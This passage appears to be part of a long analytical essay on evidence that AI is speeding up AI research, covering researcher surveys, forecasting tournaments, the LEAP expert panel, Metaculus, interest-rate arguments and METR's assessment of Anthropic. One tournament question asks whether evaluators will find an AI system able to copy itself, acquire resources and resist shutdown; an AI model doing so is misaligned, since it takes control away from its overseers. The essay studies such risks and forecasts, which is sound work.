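When Grace summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The objection is serious. In 2016, half of the answers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least an about even chance of being right, but only 21 percent of the researchers invited had replied. If those answers were typical of everyone who replied, the share among all those invited could in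 principle be anywhere from about 10 percent, if none of the others agreed, to about 90 percent, if all of them did.

If 30 percent of the researchers who didn't respond would have given the argument at least about even odds, the share for everyone invited would be 34 percent. That is well below half but still a large minority, so non-respondents would have to be much more sceptical than respondents for the idea to be a fringe opinion. The organisers found that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes bias from characteristics such as career stage less likely, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents within the same group. AI Impacts defends the method in its *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the surveys are.

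Müller and Bostrom tried to measure non-response bias by writing personally to 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and allowed them to quote his reason, which was that even drawing up such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. A survey cannot easily count people who reject its premise, and in this case they would presumably have lowered the average.

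The most recent survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports the organisers' view that this group is under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the invitations come. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, these researchers will see it first. The missing sceptics and the missing company researchers bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

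Another difficulty is that the answers were collected in December 2024 but published more than 18 months later, so respondents had not seen any of the systems that had since taken over much of the programming at the leading AI companies. Such a delay would matter little for a survey about energy or medicine.

### Academics and company researchers

Interviews can show why people disagree about acceleration, which a larger survey can't easily do. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most urgent risks.

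Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty ranked the risk among the most urgent, so at least 11 of them also had such doubts. The most common concern, raised by 18 people, was that automating AI research would make every other danger from AI worse. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that regulation would lag behind.

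Academics and company researchers disagreed mainly about what stands in the way. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path: AI systems that are very good at programming would become good at AI research with a little more work. Academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One doctoral student thought that current language models could not come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so. Fifteen interviewees, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between thinking of a good experiment and carrying it out, and often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power.

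Interviewees also described the social pressures on each side. One said that a person who brings up an intelligence explosion in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said that their leaders encouraged such conversations. People at the companies said that they had watched colleagues' objections fail one after another. But the companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have investors to impress. Company researchers have better evidence about the latest systems but also a stronger incentive to find it exciting, so the division between the two groups is a weaker guide to who is right than it seems.

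Field and colleagues' method warrants some caution. They found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. One researcher drew up the themes alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted interviewees' positions on questions such as how clear the path to automated research was. The interviews explain the participants' reasoning well, but the proportions holding each view might have been quite different with another 25 people.

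A much larger group had expressed similar doubts a few months earlier. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025, included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them in universities. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About 70 percent opposed a halt to research on such systems that would last until people could fully control them.

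The 76 percent were answering a question about the route to general intelligence, not the speed of progress, although commentators often quote the figure as a rejection of rapid progress. A researcher could think that the field needs new ideas and also expect AI systems to help find them soon. The answer does count against an intelligence explosion if current AI can't supply those ideas, because the loop would then have to wait for people. Field's academics and company researchers disagreed on this same point.

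In early October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers about AI self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, describes this as a process that can continue with little human involvement. About 26 percent thought it already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years. Only 3 percent said it would never happen.

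Respondents also rated how plausible it was that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 percent found this very plausible, 33 percent somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not plausible at all. No other survey produced figures this strong, but this one also had the weakest sample. It was a small poll that a news outlet ran a few weeks after the heads of two leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. Nearly 6 percent of respondents also thought machines far beyond the best human experts already existed, which suggests that some used very loose definitions. More than half still thought general intelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough.

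### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Researchers who build AI systems do not necessarily know when those systems will improve. The 2016 survey offers some evidence of this, because its respondents also gave dates for narrower achievements. The median respondent expected machines to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for university students. Nine years later, in 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for school pupils but is also extremely hard. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, and no robot did. These errors ran in opposite directions, so we can't correct the forecasts simply by moving every date earlier or every date later.

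They also disagreed in ways that knowledge of AI doesn't explain. Respondents with a first degree from Asia put HLMI about 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference, though they should have if technical expertise were what mattered. In Field's interviews, a professor from China said people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, which suggests that the regional pattern may not be stable.

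The median date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in between and surprised many researchers, so it was reasonable for them to revise their estimates, but a forecast that changes so much in a year had little evidence behind it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Forecasts like these can soon be checked, and surveyors could use the results to see whose longer-range answers deserve more weight, though answers to the explosion question can't yet be checked this way.

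Forecasting acceleration also requires knowledge that few AI researchers have, such as how quickly discoveries get harder and how far extra thinking can replace chips. Even economists who study these questions have not managed to measure either well. AI researchers do know how long they wait for computers, how often an idea fails, and which tasks they would happily hand over, so they can probably describe the bottlenecks better than they can estimate the final probability. Superforecasters, by contrast, have a measured record of judging probabilities but usually little experience of the research itself.

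## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and markets

Survey respondents face no penalty for being wrong, but tournament organisers score every forecast once its outcome is known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.01 points and a forecast of 10 percent gets 0.81. Traders in prediction markets and bond markets go further and stake money on their views.

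Scores are of very little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction this century at 0.4 percent and another at 3 percent. If humanity survives, they lose only 0.000016 and 0.0009 points. If it doesn't, no one will be alive to score them. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are almost as hard to score, because it may be decades away and could happen only once. Researchers have therefore used near-term questions to find out who forecasts well, and asked the same people about the distant future.

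### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read the arguments of another team. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions too distant to score, they rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

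The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2 percent and 0.4 percent.

Participants also estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, a pace that would double it in about five years. The median superforecaster put this at just under 3 percent, and the AI experts gave higher estimates. The superforecasters thought such growth very unlikely even though they gave roughly a three in four chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed.

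Months of argument hardly narrowed the disagreement about catastrophe, even though participants had a reason to persuade one another. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

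The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. So much of the dispute was about speed. The sceptics expected change from AI to take far longer than a few decades, and nothing that could happen by 2030 would have shifted that expectation much.

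### How the near-term questions turned out

By late 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI progress, and both groups had been too pessimistic about all of them. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

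| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because language models improved faster than expected and raised all the scores together. They therefore give less reason than four independent results would to think that the experts are also more likely to be right about catastrophe.

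The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

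The institute also found that correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risk were close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range scores to decide whose forecasts about the century to believe, but so far this has not been possible.

### The standing panel

The institute has since set up a larger panel, usually called LEAP, that answers new questions roughly every month for three years. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

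The median expert in LEAP's first report gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. But Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

The panel considered general intelligence in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To meet the organisers' standard, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before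 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the system by 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts gave even odds of the system arriving by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they considered 80 percent likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.80 × 0.50). On the same rough arithmetic, it is 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s.

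Superforecasters used to be more sceptical than the experts, but in this wave they expected general intelligence slightly earlier. They also raised their expectations of AI's impact by more. The panel rates impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average superforecaster's expected level for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the average expert's rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

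Experts gave an average 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5 percent. This is close to a forecast of transformative AI, since both definitions use agriculture as a benchmark. One in three is a high probability for an event of that size within fourteen years. The figure is higher than the panel's chance of general intelligence by the same date. Some panelists may think AI could transform the world without meeting the strict definition of general intelligence, and averages also give the most confident people more weight than medians do.

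### Forecasts that events overtook

In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

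The median expert expected models to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster after that. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from just over three hours to eight by early 2027. The median expert's forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown.

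An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI speeding up its own research. The organisers wrote that they had designed the questions with this mechanism in mind, and that some experts expected it to lead to an explosion of AI capabilities. On one question, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

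That conclusion is fair, but the benchmark contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leading models had solved three between them. This is real progress, but it is less dramatic than reaching a 2030 forecast in 2025 suggests.

The other questions in that wave were poor tests of acceleration. The panel forecast junior hiring at technology companies, the value of AI companies per employee, and the total power capacity of large data centres. The median expert expected capacity to reach 92 gigawatts by 2030, 2.6 times its 2024 level. Experts who foresaw an intelligence explosion would probably have given high answers to some of these questions, but AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies without much changing any of the quantities they forecast.

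In a much smaller but more direct exercise, METR (2025) worked with the institute to ask eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI would accelerate AI progress, and what would follow. The median specialist gave about a 20 percent chance that progress would reach three times its recent pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster about 8 percent. With 18 participants, these numbers are only suggestive, but neither group dismissed the possibility of such a large acceleration.

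### Rapid progress by 2030

LEAP uses three scenarios for the end of the decade in its forecasts of AI's effects. They range from a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, through a moderate one to a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

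The institute had to revise that description after readers noticed that panelists had been asked to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A predicted share of 23 percent isn't a 23 percent probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose that scenario if rapid progress happens, and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her predicted share is then 22.5 percent (0.10 × 90 plus 0.90 × 15).

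The same readers complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it described something near general intelligence. The researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That is a reasonable defence, but it means panelists had no way to indicate that they expected slower progress than the slow scenario described. The 23 percent figure shows little more than that panelists did not dismiss the rapid scenario.

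The scenarios are more useful for comparing forecasts under different assumptions. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), along with their estimates when no scenario was specified. The last row comes from a group of four AI models that the institute questioned in September, as described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

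| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no scenario assumed | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts think a catastrophe this century is about five times as likely if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the comparison doesn't prove that speed causes the danger. Rapid progress may be more likely if governments have already failed to regulate AI, and part of the higher risk would then come from that failure.

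The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Growth after rapid progress

The forecasts of economic growth are surprisingly modest. In the tenth wave, which closed on 7 July 2026, the median expert expected the advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, that is more than double their recent rate of about 2 percent. At 5 percent, output would double every 14 years instead of every 35. The median expert saw a one in ten chance that growth would reach 10 percent or more.

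This is hard to reconcile with the scenario. By then, machines that surpass the best people at mental and physical work would have existed for twenty years, which should raise growth dramatically in economists' growth models. The experts may have expected bottlenecks, slow adoption or political resistance. They may also have added something to the familiar 2 percent, which is risky here even though it is sensible in ordinary forecasting.

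For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They found that the experts' disagreement about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

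An economist who forecasts 3 percent growth may therefore accept that machine intelligence could rise quickly. When Karger and colleagues asked about policy, experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Both groups were thinking about jobs and incomes, and the measures they supported would do little about an acceleration in AI research.

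### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted questions about general AI since 2020. In late July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

The weak version requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test;
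- do well on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret;
- score at least as well as three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore every room of the first level of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice.

The stronger version adds a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and the ability to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A machine could transform AI research without being able to assemble the car, and it could also meet every condition in both lists and still be a poor researcher. The four-year gap between the two medians is therefore not a forecast of how fast AI will improve once it becomes general.

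Sarma and colleagues note that estimates for questions like these fell from about 50 years away to five years away by 2025, even where the conditions included robotics. Since then the movement has stopped or slightly reversed. The 2026 median for the stronger version is 2032, two years later than the 2025 estimates implied. Most of the change followed the release of systems that surprised nearly everyone, so it was a reasonable response to evidence. But the crowd's estimates in 2020 were wrong by decades, so its dates for the 2030s do not yet deserve much trust.

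### What interest rates imply

Prediction markets mostly cover questions that settle within a year or two, because few traders want to tie up money for decades. Bond investors, however, lend for ten or thirty years. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this fact in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of an essay they published in January 2023.

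They reason that people who expect to be much richer have less need to save, and would rather borrow and spend now. People who expect to be dead have no need to save at all. If investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, lenders would demand higher interest. Share prices are a worse guide, since a boom might raise them while a catastrophe would wipe them out. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is:

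real rate = ρ + θ × g + δ

Here ρ is the return people want merely for waiting, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, g is 2 percent and δ is negligible, the real rate is 3 percent.

If investors became certain that growth would jump to 30 percent in five years, average growth over the next ten years would be 16 percent, and the ten-year interest rate should be 17 percent. If they gave the jump only a 20 percent chance, the rate would rise from 3 percent to about 4.6 percent. That is less than a fifth of the increase under certainty, because a bond is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes. A 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, with no boom, would raise the rate to about 5.2 percent.

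Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.4 percent when the three economists published their essay, and just under 2 percent at the end of 2025. On this evidence, investors as a group put the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years far below 20 percent.

The test can't detect smaller probabilities. With a 5 percent chance of the same boom, the model's rate rises by less than half a percentage point. The actual rate rose by more than three points between the summer of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, largely because central banks were fighting inflation. If investors gave an explosion a 5 or even 10 percent chance, the effect could easily be hidden by movements of that size.

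Some economists also doubt that expected growth would push interest rates up. If the owners of AI companies took most of the gains, ordinary savers might expect to lose their jobs and so save more, which would lower rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. It seems at least as likely that the model leaves out something important, such as savers' fear of losing their jobs.

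Investors might also be wrong. A trader who foresees extinction can't collect her winnings afterwards. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that she could borrow and spend now, or bet that rates will rise once other investors agree with her. This is right in principle, but she might have to wait many years. Bond prices also reflect only the economic consequences of AI. If AI progress sped up tenfold inside a few companies while output grew slowly, as LEAP's experts seem to expect, bond prices would barely move even if investors foresaw this.

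### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on questions that resolved within about a year, mostly about politics and economics. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is an impressive advantage, but the comparison also shows that accuracy declines over longer horizons, and nobody has measured how much of the advantage remains at thirty years.

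Forecasters' recent record on AI is poor even at short range. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the companies' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. He had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he reports that his own forecasts were too low.

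The superforecasters' caution probably comes from the same habit that makes them good at other questions, which is to start from how often similar events have happened before. Most dramatic events that people predict don't happen, so this method is right nearly every time about wars, crashes and miracle technologies. In the 2022 tournament, a forecast of no change beat the typical participant. But an intelligence explosion has never happened, so the method gives it a very low probability whether or not one is coming. Experts have the opposite weakness. Many of them chose to work on AI because they already expected it to be important, and they may know too few cases of promising technologies that stalled.

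AI systems have become a third kind of forecaster. In July 2026, by the Forecasting Research Institute's own measure, a model matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. As a group, the institute's four models rate an AI catastrophe by 2050 as three times as likely as LEAP's experts do, though their individual estimates range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Their skill on ordinary questions may not extend to forecasts like these. Most questions about an intelligence explosion are conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a certain party won an election, when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

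The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, the result will count heavily against the superforecasters' other views on AI, but if he hasn't, it will hardly favour them, because the experts also thought it unlikely.

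## Measurements inside AI companies

A few private companies do most of the research that could set off an intelligence explosion, and until 2026 outsiders could only guess how much of it AI was doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since published figures on their models' work, and Anthropic has let an outside group examine its internal records. These figures are closer than any forecast to a direct observation of the feedback loop Good described.

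People who discuss the figures often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that AI speeds up AI research, much as better microscopes sped up biology. The second is that this speed-up is growing as the models improve. The third is that the process sustains itself, with each improvement adding enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, mixed evidence on whether the speed-up is still growing, and little evidence on whether the process sustains itself.

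### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

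In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the information it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient the algorithms had become, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests.

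Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers improvement on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder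 to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

METR disclosed other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also needs the goodwill of AI companies to get access again. Which answer Anthropic would have preferred is less clear. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but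 its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In its report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

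The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, allows for scatter in the scores under one method of calculation. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores showed, which would make the later rise look too steep. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. With the invented numbers, an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a comparison that includes the rivals misleading.

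The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone could argue from public models alone that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The best models also increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the latest scores harder to interpret.

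### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. Anthropic had been using more computing power for training every year, so computing power could explain a faster pace only if that growth had sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It published no calculation for this figure and called the judgement substantially uncertain. If we read the 80 percent as a share of the increase in pace, we can calculate the contribution from AI that it implies.

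| METR's estimate of the current pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without AI's added help | Speed-up from that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest across analysis choices) | 1.02 | 1.1 times |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 2.9 (highest across analysis choices) | 1.38 | 2.1 times |

On METR's main figures, the added help from AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so "twice as fast, mostly because of AI" need not mean that AI has doubled the pace of research. AI's total contribution could be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using it to some extent before October 2025.

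According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This does not flatly contradict METR, since training compute is only one input and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But it makes the 80 percent figure seem less certain, and Naam notes that their analysis does not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

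In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was a speedup just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

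The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic had made a doubling a test of how much risk its models pose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

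### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model thought on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

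METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half waiting for experiments and discussing the results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, she finishes the same project only about 1.85 times as fast. She may also use AI for extra analyses that she would never have thought worth doing by hand. These might count towards her twelvefold estimate without advancing the next model by much.

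People can also badly misjudge how AI affects their own work, including whether it helps at all. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. The developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the ones for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it shows very little about how useful AI is now.

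The trial has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that between 30 and 50 percent of developers were withholding some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so METR thought its new estimate of AI's benefit was likely too low. The polls' estimates are probably too high.

METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

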